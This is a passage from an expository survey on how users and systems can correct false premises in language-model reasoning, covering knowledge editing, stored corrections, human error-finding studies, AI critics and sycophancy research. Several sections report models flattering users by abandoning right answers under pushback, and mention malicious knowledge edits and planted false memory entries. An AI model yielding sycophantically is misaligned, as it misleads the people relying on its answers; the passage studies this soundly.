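Here h is the edited model's internal state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" the person, and e is the original model's state when it reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence. The term is zero when the two states match. Another term keeps the edit from changing the states for a few other people. With this method, the three models answered 62–71% of the further-step questions, a higher share than with their original facts.

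Fine-tuning also changed answers it should have left alone. After an edit, one model still correctly answered only 42% of the questions it had previously gotten right about the same relation for other subjects, such as other people's citizenship. Another model answered 26% correctly. LEGIBLE raised these figures to 66% and 46%, but the models still got many of the questions wrong. A comparable edit about copper might leave the answer about a copper pan unchanged but change the answer about an iron one.

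Putting the new fact in the model's context doesn't guarantee that the model will work out its consequences either. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) tested both weight edits and edits supplied in the context. Both methods usually changed the model's answer about the fact itself but did much worse on questions requiring several steps. The gap was larger for smaller models.

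Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made the most controlled comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either through fine-tuning or in its context. To keep the model from relying on its earlier training, they used invented facts and nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". A model that has learned this should also be able to infer that glon are less dangerous than femp.

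In one test, the model received facts about fictional celebrities that went from name to description, and then had to give the name when shown the description. Its accuracy was nearly perfect with the facts in context and close to 0% after fine-tuning on them. Context also worked much better than fine-tuning for simple syllogisms, which combine two statements to reach a third. The advantage almost disappeared in a harder test, where the model was given only a new thing's category and had to infer its properties.

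These results favor memory, but they don't test its main weakness, which is finding the relevant facts. Lampinen and colleagues put the whole set of facts, or a large sample of it, into the context, so the model didn't have to search for the relevant ones. With the largest sets, they used only an eighth of the documents, partly because longer contexts made the model perform worse. A memory with thousands of corrections would need a search, which could fail as TeachMe's often did.

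Stored sentences have a practical advantage over edited weights because a different model can use them, while a weight edit would have to be repeated for each new model. In the bank study, Mistral Large succeeded on 28.9% of attempts when it used rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had accumulated on the same tasks, compared with 17.0% when it used rules it had accumulated itself.

Lampinen and colleagues also combined the two approaches. They had a model read the facts in context and write out what followed from them, then added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the larger set often worked as well as giving the model the facts in context, or better. For a correction about copper, the extra data might include statements about pans, wires and pipes. But the model would write those statements itself, so if it took the correction too broadly, it could also write that steel is not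 magnetic and then be trained on that error.

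## Can people find the false premise behind a wrong answer?

A person can correct a false premise only if the wrong answer rests on one, and many wrong answers don't. Tafjord and colleagues classified 51 of Entailer's errors and found that only a third came from a false belief. The table gives the full breakdown and divides the 47% due to faulty reasoning into four types.

| Cause | Share | Example |
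|---|---|---|
| False belief | 33% | Plants in a desert grow closer together, because plants do so to conserve water |
| Premise that nearly repeats the answer | 20% | "X", because of a reworded "X" |
| Step that plainly doesn't follow | 10% | New leaves grow in the fall, because old leaves fall then and new leaves grow |
| One possible means treated as the only one | 9% | Cooking requires a fire, because cooking requires heat and fire can supply heat |
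| Overlooked exception | 8% | Seeds are often found inside a strawberry, because they are often found inside fruits |
| Faulty question | 20% | The answer depends on whether "animal" includes humans |

A user can correct the desert proof by marking a premise as false. When a premise nearly repeats a wrong answer, marking it as false adds little to saying the answer is wrong. In the cooking proof, both premises are true, and a careful reader can object that a stove also supplies heat. The strawberry proof is harder because the premises and the step all look acceptable, so a reader who didn't already know where a strawberry carries its seeds would probably accept the conclusion.

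These shares may not hold for wrong answers in general, because the researchers classified only questions that Entailer got right when it answered directly. In its best configuration, Entailer got about 124 of the 500 questions wrong, so the analysis probably covers fewer than half of its mistakes. False beliefs may be more common among the rest, where the direct answer was also wrong, since a strong false belief could cause errors in both methods.

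Six annotators rated Entailer's proofs, but only proofs of right answers. They judged about 90% of the premises correct and only one incorrect. They were unsure about nearly all the rest, which were mostly vague statements such as "Claws are used for cracking open shells." So even in elementary science, readers couldn't always judge whether a premise was correct. The annotators preferred Entailer's proofs to Macaw's explanations by 57% to 23%, but that doesn't necessarily mean the proofs help people find mistakes.

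### Students looking for planted errors

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether people can find errors in worked solutions to school arithmetic problems. Each of 125 undergraduates reviewed ten solutions of four to seven steps. One solution was correct, and the other nine each contained a different type of planted error, such as a slip in calculation or a wrong unit conversion. The students judged whether each solution was right and, if they thought it was wrong, named the faulty step.

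The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four formats. The baseline was plain text. A second format highlighted the text in color and revealed it one step at a time, a third looked like computer code, and a fourth showed the solution as a graph with quantities as nodes and operations as links. All but the plain text included a summary of the problem.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
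|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted text in steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The figures for locating the wrong step are more informative than those for judging the solution. A student who called every solution wrong would have judged 90% of them correctly, better than any group's average, but picking a step at random would have located only about 14–25% of the errors. Students therefore did find most of the errors when the solutions were in plain text, and a clearer layout helped them find more.

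The differences in time between formats were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in accuracy among the three interactive formats. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for accuracy, location and time, which is almost certainly a mistake for at least two of them. A separate comparison, with its own statistic, shows that the graph had a clear advantage over plain text in locating errors. But the graph also had the summary and the colors, so we can't attribute the whole advantage to drawing the reasoning as a graph.

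These students could have solved the problems themselves. One problem asks for the area of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. Anyone who can work out that the room is 5 feet by 10 feet can check a solution without relying on it. The researchers correctly argue that checking a solution is a different task from producing one, but someone who can do both can compare the solution with their own answer, unlike a patient reading a model's reasoning about an unfamiliar drug.

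Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so students had good reason to be suspicious after the first few. People who use a model that is usually right would probably read less carefully. Because each student saw only one correct solution, the study provides little evidence about how often people object to sound reasoning.

### Tools for editing the reasoning

Outside an experiment, many people may not read the reasoning. In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype called Hippo with 16 regular chatbot users. Eleven said they looked at a model's reasoning in three out of ten uses or fewer.

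Hippo divides a model's chain of thought into a tree of topics. Users can add, edit, delete or regenerate any part of the tree, and the model then writes its answer from the edited reasoning. Hippo also pauses where the reasoning depends on information about the user, such as their budget for a trip, and prompts the user for it.

Each participant considered one ethical dilemma with Hippo and another with the reasoning shown as editable text. On a seven-point scale, they rated their awareness of the model's assumptions 6.25 on average with Hippo and 4.69 with the text. They also felt more in control with Hippo. Their satisfaction with the final response and their caution in reading it did not differ significantly between the two.

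Participants rarely changed the reasoning unless Hippo asked them a question. With the plain text, only four added their own experiences or opinions. One participant said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." We can't tell from the study whether anyone found a false premise, because the dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of parents with cognitive decline, had no official answers. The study suggests that people contribute more when the system asks about a particular point. That works for missing personal details, which a model can often detect. But a model that assigns high probability to the claim that copper is magnetic would be unlikely to generate a question about it.

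Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues (2025) did measure accuracy in *Vis-CoT*. Their tool draws a chain of thought as a graph. The user can flag a step, cut it along with everything that depends on it, or attach a new step for the model to continue from. In one example, the model correctly counted 98 animal legs on a farm and then added two for the farmer. The user cut that step, which restored the right answer.

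The paper reports that people using the tool reached 91.7% accuracy on school arithmetic, compared with 74.8% when they could only accept a solution or have the model start again. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the figures were 94.1% and 79.5%. This is weak evidence that the graph helped people find errors, because the 24 participants had backgrounds in computer science or related fields and could probably have solved the arithmetic unaided, and the study did not test them without the model. The reference list also credits several well-known works to the wrong authors, which raises doubts about how carefully the researchers prepared the rest of the paper. They acknowledge that the method depends on users' ability to spot the errors.

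### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Showing people the reasons for an answer can make them less likely to question it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional model. Half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, links to sources, or both. The table shows how often people submitted the same answer as the model.

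| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. Explanations made people more confident and more likely to agree, whether the answer was right or wrong. For wrong answers without sources, adding an explanation cut the share of people who said they were likely to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. This is a problem for any method that relies on users to object.

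In three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, the stated facts contradicted the answer. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. The contradictions seem to have helped people reject wrong answers, though the gap may partly reflect which three questions they occurred in.

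The arithmetic students may have done better partly because they were told to look for a faulty step, while the people in this study only had to answer a question. The two studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the instructions, but they suggest that an interface should display individual premises and ask users to judge them.

Sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten points when there was no explanation. They could help a person who can't judge a premise from memory, but only if the person reads them, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When the model was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they clicked a link and 24% if they didn't, but people who click may also be more careful in general.

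### How many statements does a person have to check?

TeachMe's users averaged 2.7 actions per question with one-step proofs. A longer proof contains more statements than anyone would want to check, so the user needs a way to choose which ones to check. Programmers face a similar problem when a program gives a wrong result after thousands of computations. Ehud Shapiro presented a method he developed for this problem in *Algorithmic program debugging* (1983).

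Caballero, Riesco and Silva (2017) explain the general procedure in *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging*. The debugger arranges the computation as a tree, with the wrong result at the top and the results it depends on below. The programmer then answers prompts from the debugger about whether particular results are correct. The debugger searches for a wrong result that depends only on correct ones, because the code that produced it must contain a fault.

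*Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)* (Insa and Silva, 2011) gives a short example. A program that should sort numbers in ascending order turns the list 1, 3 into 3, 1, and the programmer confirms that this is wrong. The debugger then asks about three intermediate results in turn. The programmer says that sorting a list containing only 3 should give 3, that inserting 1 into that list should not give 3, 1, and that inserting 1 into an empty list should give 1. Inserting 1 into the list containing 3 gives a wrong result although the insertion it depends on is right, so the fault must be in the rule for inserting a number. The programmer found this rule, which has a comparison sign the wrong way round, without reading the code.

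A search of this kind always finds a fault if the answers are correct. The debugger starts at the wrong result, moves to a wrong result below it if there is one, and repeats. The tree is finite, so the debugger eventually reaches a wrong result with no wrong results below it.

The same search works on an entailment proof. It ends either at a false premise that has no premises of its own or at a false statement whose premises are all true. In the second case, the step from the premises to the statement must be invalid. In the strawberry proof, a user who knows that the conclusion is false and accepts both premises could infer that the step is invalid, even though it looks reasonable.

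Suppose that every statement in a proof has two premises and that the tree is d levels deep. A user who knows that the conclusion is false judges its two premises, moves to a false one, judges the two premises beneath it, and so on. This takes at most two judgments per level:

judgments needed ≤ 2d

statements at the bottom of the tree = 2ᵈ

In a tree of depth three, the user makes at most 6 judgments, while checking every statement at the bottom takes 8. At depth ten, the figures are 20 and 1,024. Checking only the bottom would also miss invalid steps above it.

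The saving would have been small for Entailer because its proofs were short. Of its proofs for the 500 OBQA questions, 162 had one level, 232 had two and 106 had three. Insa and Silva's simulations with 28 programs show that the method matters more for long arguments. They placed a fault at every possible point in each program's tree and counted the questions needed to find it. Searching down from the top required asking about an average of 21% of the results in the tree, while working up from the bottom required 51%. Shapiro's preferred strategy, which picks a result that divides the remaining tree roughly in half, required 15%. In the largest tree, with 4,619 results, searching from the top took about 21 questions and working from the bottom took about 2,300.

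The simulated programmer in these tests always knew the right answer. For a person reading a proof, the statements in the middle may be much harder to judge than those at the bottom. A user might know that metal expands when heated but not whether a particular bridge needs a wider expansion joint. To follow false statements down from the conclusion, the user has to judge the claim about the joint before the one about metal. Some debuggers let the user answer "don't know" and move to another statement, but the search then covers more of the tree. A user who can judge only the bottom statements again has to check up to 1,024 of them at a depth of ten.

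A wrong judgment can also make the search miss the fault. For example, if the user accepts a false statement, the search skips everything beneath it, including the fault. With 95% accuracy and independent mistakes, a user would get 6 judgments in a row right about 74% of the time and 20 in a row only about 36% of the time. Some arguments may have a flaw that nobody can locate. The search also skips false premises beneath a true statement. The user can still find the current error, but the skipped premises remain uncorrected and could affect another answer.

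Counting questions leaves out how long each one takes. Caballero and colleagues estimate debugging time with a simple sum:

total time = time to build the tree + time to answer question 1 + time to answer question 2 + …

They mention a debugger that asked a programmer a single question more than 1,400 lines long. Shapiro proposed the method in 1982, but they wrote in 2017 that it had still not moved from academia into industry. They mainly blame the time and memory needed to build and store large trees, but users also complained about the number and difficulty of the questions. Premises in plain English are shorter, but even a short one can take a long time to check when the subject is unfamiliar.

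### AI critics that point to suspect steps

Another way to shorten the search is to have an AI critic mark the statements that look wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of annotated errors for testing such critics, cites an earlier experiment in which people who checked summaries with the help of AI critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. This figure doesn't measure how much time people spent on mistaken critiques.

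The gains were smaller in an experiment on problems that were harder for the people than for the model. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) used questions from China's university entrance exam, among other tests. On the mathematics questions, a small Qwen model was right 46.1% of the time. People who reviewed its answers were right 53.1% of the time, and people who reviewed its critiques of those answers were right 56.3% of the time. The critiques may also save effort. In a test of English with a larger model, people took about 22 minutes to answer the questions themselves and 15 minutes to review the critiques. The accuracy figures don't show whether people located the mistakes, since they could reach the right answer without doing so.

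Checking a critic's false alarms can use up the time the critic was meant to save. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured how AI overseers judge work with and without a detailed trace of the procedure behind it. Adding the trace reduced the share of flawed items they missed from 1.4% to zero, but raised the share of sound items they rejected from 39% to 60%. Kim and colleagues found the opposite effect in people, who became more accepting when given explanations.

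The paper applies these results to 1,000 items, half of them flawed. With the trace, the overseer catches 7 more flawed items but raises 105 more false alarms, so the trace is worth using only if missing an error is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio would be worse with a model that is usually right. If only 50 of the 1,000 items were flawed and the rates stayed the same, the overseer with the trace would reject all 50 along with 570 sound ones. A person checking the overseer's warnings would find a real error in about one of every 12 and might well start to ignore them.

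False alarms fell by up to 32 points when each retrieved item was labeled with the answer option it described. An entailment proof already connects each premise to the conclusion it supports, which might help a critic in a similar way, though the paper doesn't test that.

Critics can also miss errors because they lack information that the user has. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a system in which separate AI critics check an agent's code, charts and final output. In 41 sessions, about 8% of the total, every critic approved the work but the user rejected it. The paper attributes these failures to information that wasn't available to the system, for example when an agent correctly carried out a request that the user had worded wrongly. Another critic of the same type would have caught few of them. A critic of proofs would have the same difficulty with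 a premise that is false only in the user's situation, such as a wrong assumption about their budget.

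## What happens when the correction is wrong?

A user can know that an answer is wrong and still blame the wrong premise. Suppose someone asks TeachMe whether a magnet can attract a US nickel. The system answers that it can, because the coin is made of nickel and nickel is magnetic. The user has tried it and knows that the coin doesn't stick. The false premise is that the coin is made of nickel, since it is three-quarters copper. But the user marks "Nickel is magnetic" as false, and TeachMe stores "Nickel is not magnetic."

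On its next attempt, the system answers that a magnet can't attract the coin, because the coin is made of nickel and nickel is not magnetic. The answer is right, so the user approves it, and TeachMe stores both premises, even though they are false. Later, someone asks whether a magnet can attract a wire made of pure nickel. The search finds the stored premise that nickel is not magnetic, the program builds a proof on it, and the system answers no. Without the correction, it would probably have got this question right.

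A system that gave more weight to its own beliefs might avoid this error, but it would also be more likely to keep believing that copper is magnetic after a user had correctly denied it. "Copper is not magnetic" and "Nickel is not magnetic" have the same form, and the system can't tell from the sentences alone which one is true. It needs more information about metals to accept the first and reject the second.

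### How often models give up right answers and keep wrong ones

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user regardless of the evidence. Many studies measure only how often a model gives up a right answer, but several from 2026 also measure how often the same model corrects a wrong one.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) also used the same pushback for right and wrong answers. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, instead had a user suggest a particular wrong answer when the model was right, and gave the model a reference note supporting the right answer when it was wrong. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations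 in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, told 23 open models that a group of other AI models unanimously disagreed with them. The group was right in some trials and wrong in others.

| Study and test | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Lee, Qwen3-4B | 13.6% | 43.2% |
| *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Qwen and Llama models | 41.8% and 43.1% | 12.5% and 14.0% |
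| Ma and colleagues, averages for four models | 17–74% | 54–64% |
| Hussain and Nielbo, general-knowledge multiple choice (MMLU) | 22.8% | 59.6% |
| Hussain and Nielbo, short factual answers (SimpleQA) | 71.0% | 94.3% |

Every model here made both kinds of error. Their rates can't be compared across rows because the messages carried different amounts of information. "Are you sure?" adds no information, so the model can only improve by rechecking its work, which takes tokens (fragments of words). When Lee limited Qwen3-4B to 96 tokens per reply, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and pushback slightly lowered its accuracy. With up to 1,024 tokens, pushback raised accuracy by 5.7 points. Rechecking helps less when there is nothing to work out. For short factual answers, *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges with no new information turned right answers wrong but didn't correct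 wrong ones.

Lee gives a formula for the net effect of objecting to every answer:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Suppose a model has accuracy a before a teacher objects to all its answers, and then corrects a share c of its wrong answers and gives up a share k of its right ones. Objecting raises accuracy if a is below c ÷ (c + k), which is 76% for Qwen3-4B. A real teacher would be more selective. If the teacher objects to a share h of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones, accuracy changes by h(1 − a)c − fak. For a model with 90% accuracy and Qwen3-4B's values of c and k, objecting to everything would lower accuracy by about 8 points, while objecting to 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones would raise it by about 2 points. The formula covers only the current question, but a stored mistake can also cause errors in later answers.

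Ma and colleagues' results are discouraging for human correctors in particular. The share of wrong answers that models corrected was 7 to 15 points lower when the same reference note was presented as the user's own opinion. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B switched from 91% of its right answers when the user simply suggested a wrong one, but corrected 56% of its wrong answers when given a true passage as the user's opinion. Part of this gap may exist because the suggestion named an answer and the passage did not.

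Prior belief seemed strongest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The reference notes corrected only 7–17% of wrong answers there, compared with 59–90% on the other three datasets. But the researchers had to build the TruthfulQA notes from whole Wikipedia pages, so some may have been weak evidence.

Larger commercial models also differ in what makes them change an answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with eleven models, with and without a line of pushback. Six of the models also answered arithmetic questions. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points, and often redid the calculation in its reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and usually showed no new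 calculation. Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, likewise found that among seven assistants, those more willing to update weren't necessarily better at telling good suggestions from bad.

How a model responds to an objection also depends on the wording. On moral questions, Huang and Zhang found almost no correlation across models between yielding to a stated opinion and yielding to an expression of doubt. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly doubted the answer. A model's response to "Are you sure?" may therefore be a poor guide to how it would treat a specific claim such as "Nickel is not magnetic."

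Showing the reasoning can make a model less likely to change its answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Huang and Zhang replaced some of Sonnet's earlier answers with prewritten derivations. When the user expressed doubt, a correct derivation made Sonnet less likely to abandon a right answer, and one with a planted error made it less likely to abandon a wrong answer. Sonnet still corrected the faulty derivation in 38–57% of its replies, while it abandoned the correct one in only 4–6%. But the benefit of a correct derivation was uncertain on new problems.

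### Can a model learn to yield only to good corrections?

Telling a model to stand firm mostly trades one error for another, because the model abandons fewer right answers but rejects more correct suggestions. Hussain and Nielbo tested five prompts designed to reduce conformity. The most effective one raised the share of right answers that models kept by 7.9 points on MMLU, but it lowered the share of correct suggestions they accepted by 15.3 points. Another of the five, which the researchers wrote themselves, asked models to decide on the merits and favor neither side. It raised the first share by 4.9 points and lowered the second by 10.7.

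Training had similar side effects. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its right answers under pressure. On the fact-checking questions, the share of right answers it abandoned fell by 33 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected when given evidence also fell, by about 50 points. Training models both to keep right answers and to correct wrong ones worked better, though the two abilities still didn't improve together in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

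Hussain and Nielbo found that, in mathematics and the physical sciences, asking models to reason step by step before answering raised the share of right answers they kept by 7.2 percentage points and the share of correct suggestions they accepted by 9.6 points. In subjects that depend on recall, it changed neither rate significantly. The researchers divided the subjects this way only after seeing a pattern in the results, but an independent rater who knew only the criterion classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that general reasoning prompts didn't reliably reduce harmful changes while preserving good ones.

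Most premises in TeachMe's proofs are facts that a model has to remember or look up, such as whether nickel is magnetic. It can't check them by redoing a calculation, as it can with a sum. For corrections to such premises, searching a reliable reference work would probably help more than further reasoning. Hussain and Nielbo predict this too but didn't test it.

### False and conflicting entries in memory

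None of these experiments stored the user's claim and tested its effect on a different question. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer by giving models factual questions along with memories of a user's earlier remarks that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a recollection from school that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of the questions correctly without memory and 56–63% with seven memory systems. The questions themselves didn't mention the user's opinion, so the drop in accuracy came from the stored text.

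One false entry can also cause errors about related facts. In BeliefBank, a 2021 system that stored a model's own answers, Kassner and colleagues found that the stored error "A poodle is not a mammal" caused the model to reverse its earlier answer that a poodle is a dog.

As a memory grows, its entries may also contradict each other. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues name three causes that TeachMe doesn't handle: a user may be inconsistent, may state a fact that holds only in some contexts, or may disagree with another user. In the coin example, the first user might later test a nickel wire and add "Nickel is magnetic" without deleting the earlier denial. A search by word overlap would tend to return both sentences, and which one the model used would depend on its scores.

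The other two causes don't require anyone to be wrong. "A magnet can't attract a nickel" is true of the US coin but false of Canadian five-cent coins from the 1960s and 1970s, which are almost pure nickel. Users in Chicago and Toronto could store contradictory sentences that are both true, and deleting either one would lose a fact.

Models handle conflicting entries badly even when one is plainly out of date. Xiang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, using Mem0, on questions about preferences that a user had changed. The model answered 53% correctly when the search returned only the new preference, and 26% when it returned both the old and new ones.

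### Sources, confirmation and scope

A simple precaution is to store each correction with the user's name, the date and the question that prompted it. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system from Huawei that links memories to the messages they came from. In the coin case, this record would show that "Nickel is not magnetic" is based on one person's experience with one coin, and that the Chicago and Toronto entries came from different places. But it wouldn't stop the model from using the false sentence to answer the question about the wire unless the system also used the record to decide whom to trust.

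A trust score based on past success could mislead, because the coin correction did produce a right answer. A cited source doesn't prove accuracy either. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with older models that rebuttals containing citations caused the highest rate of changes from right to wrong answers. A record of sources would also help to trace deliberately planted false entries.

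The system could instead ask the user to confirm the correction before storing it. "Are you sure that nickel isn't magnetic?" would catch an accidental click, but the coin user would sincerely say yes. Asking about a consequence, such as whether a pure nickel wire would also fail to stick to a magnet, works only if the user knows the answer or can try it. Asking how the user knows would be more useful. The user would describe the coin, and the system could point out that the other premise might be the false one.

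Asking the model to confirm its own answer does not reliably protect against a wrong correction. When Xiang and colleagues added an "Are you sure?" step to four memory setups, average performance fell by 10–28%. Telling the model to use memory only when appropriate helped when stored opinions conflicted with evidence, but it made all the setups worse at using valid preferences.

Limiting a correction's scope would limit the harm it does if it is wrong. MindMemOS sorts corrections made in conversation into those for the current task, those for a particular setting and those that should last, and TellOnce similarly stores conditions with its rules. If the system stored "Nickel is not magnetic" as applying only to US five-cent coins, the correction would not affect the question about the wire. But if it had likewise limited "Copper is not magnetic" to pennies, it would not have applied that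 correction to the copper pan. A narrow scope suits the Chicago and Toronto entries better, because those facts are about particular coins.

Retraction lets a later correction replace an earlier one. MindMemOS periodically looks for conflicts in its memory and archives entries that newer ones have superseded. On a test made of facts followed by contradictory updates, this cleanup raised accuracy with GPT-5 mini from 54.5% to 58.5%. The test counts the newest statement as correct even if it is false. One question asks what the Japanese comics artist Nobuhiro Watsuki is famous for. Before the cleanup, the system gave the true answer, *Rurouni Kenshin*. Afterward, it gave the answer the test counted as correct, an American cartoon that Watsuki had nothing to do with.

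If the newest entry always overrode earlier ones, the coin user's denial would therefore replace a true sentence about nickel. The next user could restore the true sentence, if anyone noticed the problem.

### Finding the cheapest beliefs to give up

Deleting a false sentence isn't enough if other entries depend on it. If TeachMe had stored its wrong answer about the nickel wire, removing "Nickel is not magnetic" would leave that answer in memory. Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system handled this by recording the reasons for each belief. When a belief lost its support, the program withdrew it, along with any beliefs that depended on it and had no other support. When two beliefs conflicted, the program traced their reasons back to the underlying assumptions and withdrew one of those assumptions.

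When assumptions conflict, BeliefBank's constraint solver uses weights to choose which to withdraw. The weight of a belief or rule is the penalty for giving it up, and the solver looks for the choice with the lowest total penalty.

The coin case needs three statements: "Nickel is magnetic", "The coin is made of nickel" and "A magnet attracts the coin". Suppose the model labels the first true with a weight of 0.90 and the second true with a weight of 0.60. The user has seen that the third is false, and this correction gets a weight of 0.95. A rule with a weight of 1.00 connects the statements: if the first two are true, so is the third. (BeliefBank's rules mostly had a single condition, but this type of solver can handle two.) The two beliefs, the correction and the rule can't all hold, and these invented weights give the following penalties for giving one up.

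| What the solver gives up | Cost from the observation alone | Cost if the user also denies that nickel is magnetic |
|---|---|---|
| "Nickel is magnetic" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "The coin is made of nickel" | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| The observation that the coin doesn't stick | 0.95 | 1.75 |
| The rule | 1.00 | 1.80 |

With only the observation, the solver correctly drops the false premise about the coin. The last column adds the user's denial of "Nickel is magnetic" with a weight of 0.80. This raises the penalty for every option that keeps that premise by 0.80, so the solver drops the true premise instead. Any weight above 0.30 would have the same result. The user correctly reported what the coin did but was wrong about why, so a system should record the observation and the diagnosis separately and give the diagnosis much less weight.

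More evidence can reverse the mistake. Suppose another user reports, with a weight of 0.95, that a pure nickel wire does stick to a magnet. Giving up "Nickel is magnetic" would now also mean rejecting this report, for a total rejected weight of 1.85. The total for giving up "The coin is made of nickel" is still 1.40, so the solver restores the true belief without anyone finding and deleting the false correction.

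This works only if the system has a rule connecting the wire to the general claim about nickel. Even though Kassner and colleagues gave BeliefBank its rules in advance and tuned the weights on separate facts, the solver sometimes reversed true beliefs, as it did with the rat and the cat. TeachMe's memory contains plain sentences with no rules, so a language model would have to supply the rules and could get them wrong. The Chicago and Toronto users are both right, but the solver would reject whichever sentence had the lower weight unless someone had first rewritten them to say which country's coin they meant.

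## Does correcting the displayed premise correct what produced the answer?

A false premise in a model's explanation may not be what caused its wrong answer. Suppose a model answers that a magnet attracts a penny and adds that copper is magnetic. A mistaken belief about copper may have led to that answer. But the model may also have answered "yes" because its training text often mentions coins and magnets together, and then added the claim about copper as a plausible reason. In that case, a user who tells it that copper isn't magnetic corrects the explanation but not the cause of the answer. The model may give another reason for the same answer, or it may correct its answer about the penny but still say that a magnet attracts an aluminum coin.

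### What choosing by proof guarantees

Entailer and TeachMe avoid part of this problem because a program chooses the answer by comparing proof scores. Tafjord and colleagues can therefore call the proofs faithful by definition. If a correction lowers the score of a premise far enough, the program has to drop the proof, even if the model would still give the old answer when asked directly. The answer changes under this condition:

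best remaining proof score of the wrong answer < best proof score of the right answer

After a correction eliminates one proof of a wrong answer, the program may still give that answer because of a second proof, as in the penny session. The first proof was then sufficient for the answer but not necessary. The program displays the second proof, though, so the user can see what the answer now depends on and correct that too.

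Only the selection rule provides this guarantee. It failed for about 15% of the test questions in a variant that returned the most confident answer, whether that confidence came from a proof or a direct score. Invented scores for the earlier question about what a plant needs to benefit from rain illustrate the failure. Suppose the model gives "dirt" a direct score of 0.97, but its best proof of "dirt" scores 0.60 and its best proof of "xylem" scores 0.90. The standard program would answer "xylem". The variant would answer "dirt" and could support it only with the weaker proof. Refuting every premise of that proof would leave the 0.97 unchanged, unless the correction also happened to lower the direct score. Tafjord and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy from this variant, so there was little reason to give up the guarantee.

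### Causes hidden in the scores

Even in the standard version, the proof doesn't show the user why the network scores a premise high or low. When the network scores a premise, its input can also include the question and the proposed answer. A premise might then score well partly because the answer looks plausible, even though the proof presents the premise as support for the answer. Scoring the same premise with and without the answer in the input would test for this.

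Dalvi Mishra and colleagues report a mistake about gills in which an irrelevant stored sentence apparently changed the answer without being one of its premises. A user reading the proof would therefore have had no reason to object to that sentence.

A premise that nearly repeats the answer causes a different problem. Let X be the answer, X′ a rewording of it and p₂ a harmless second premise. If the model scores p₂ and the reasoning step close to 1, and scores the two wordings about equally, then:

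proof score of X = d(X′) × d(p₂) × e(X′, p₂ ⊢ X) ≈ d(X)

When a premise only rewords the answer, choosing by proof amounts to choosing by direct score. Entailer's checks can't catch this, because the model rates the rewording as true and any statement follows from a rewording of itself. About 10 of the 51 wrong answers that Tafjord and colleagues classified were of this type.

Some premises restate the answer less obviously. For the claim that Jupiter is the largest planet, the paper gives the premises that the largest planet has the greatest mass and that Jupiter has the greatest mass in the solar system. The second premise probably draws on the same knowledge as the answer. If the model had said that Saturn was the largest planet, correcting the premise about Saturn's mass would have done little more than correct the answer.

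### Correcting a structure and asking again

With a free-form chain of thought, the model writes the answer itself, rather than a program computing it from the reasoning. The model has both the question and its own reasoning in context, and it may rely on either. Researchers therefore have to measure how much the answer depends on the reasoning, usually by altering a step and checking whether the answer changes.

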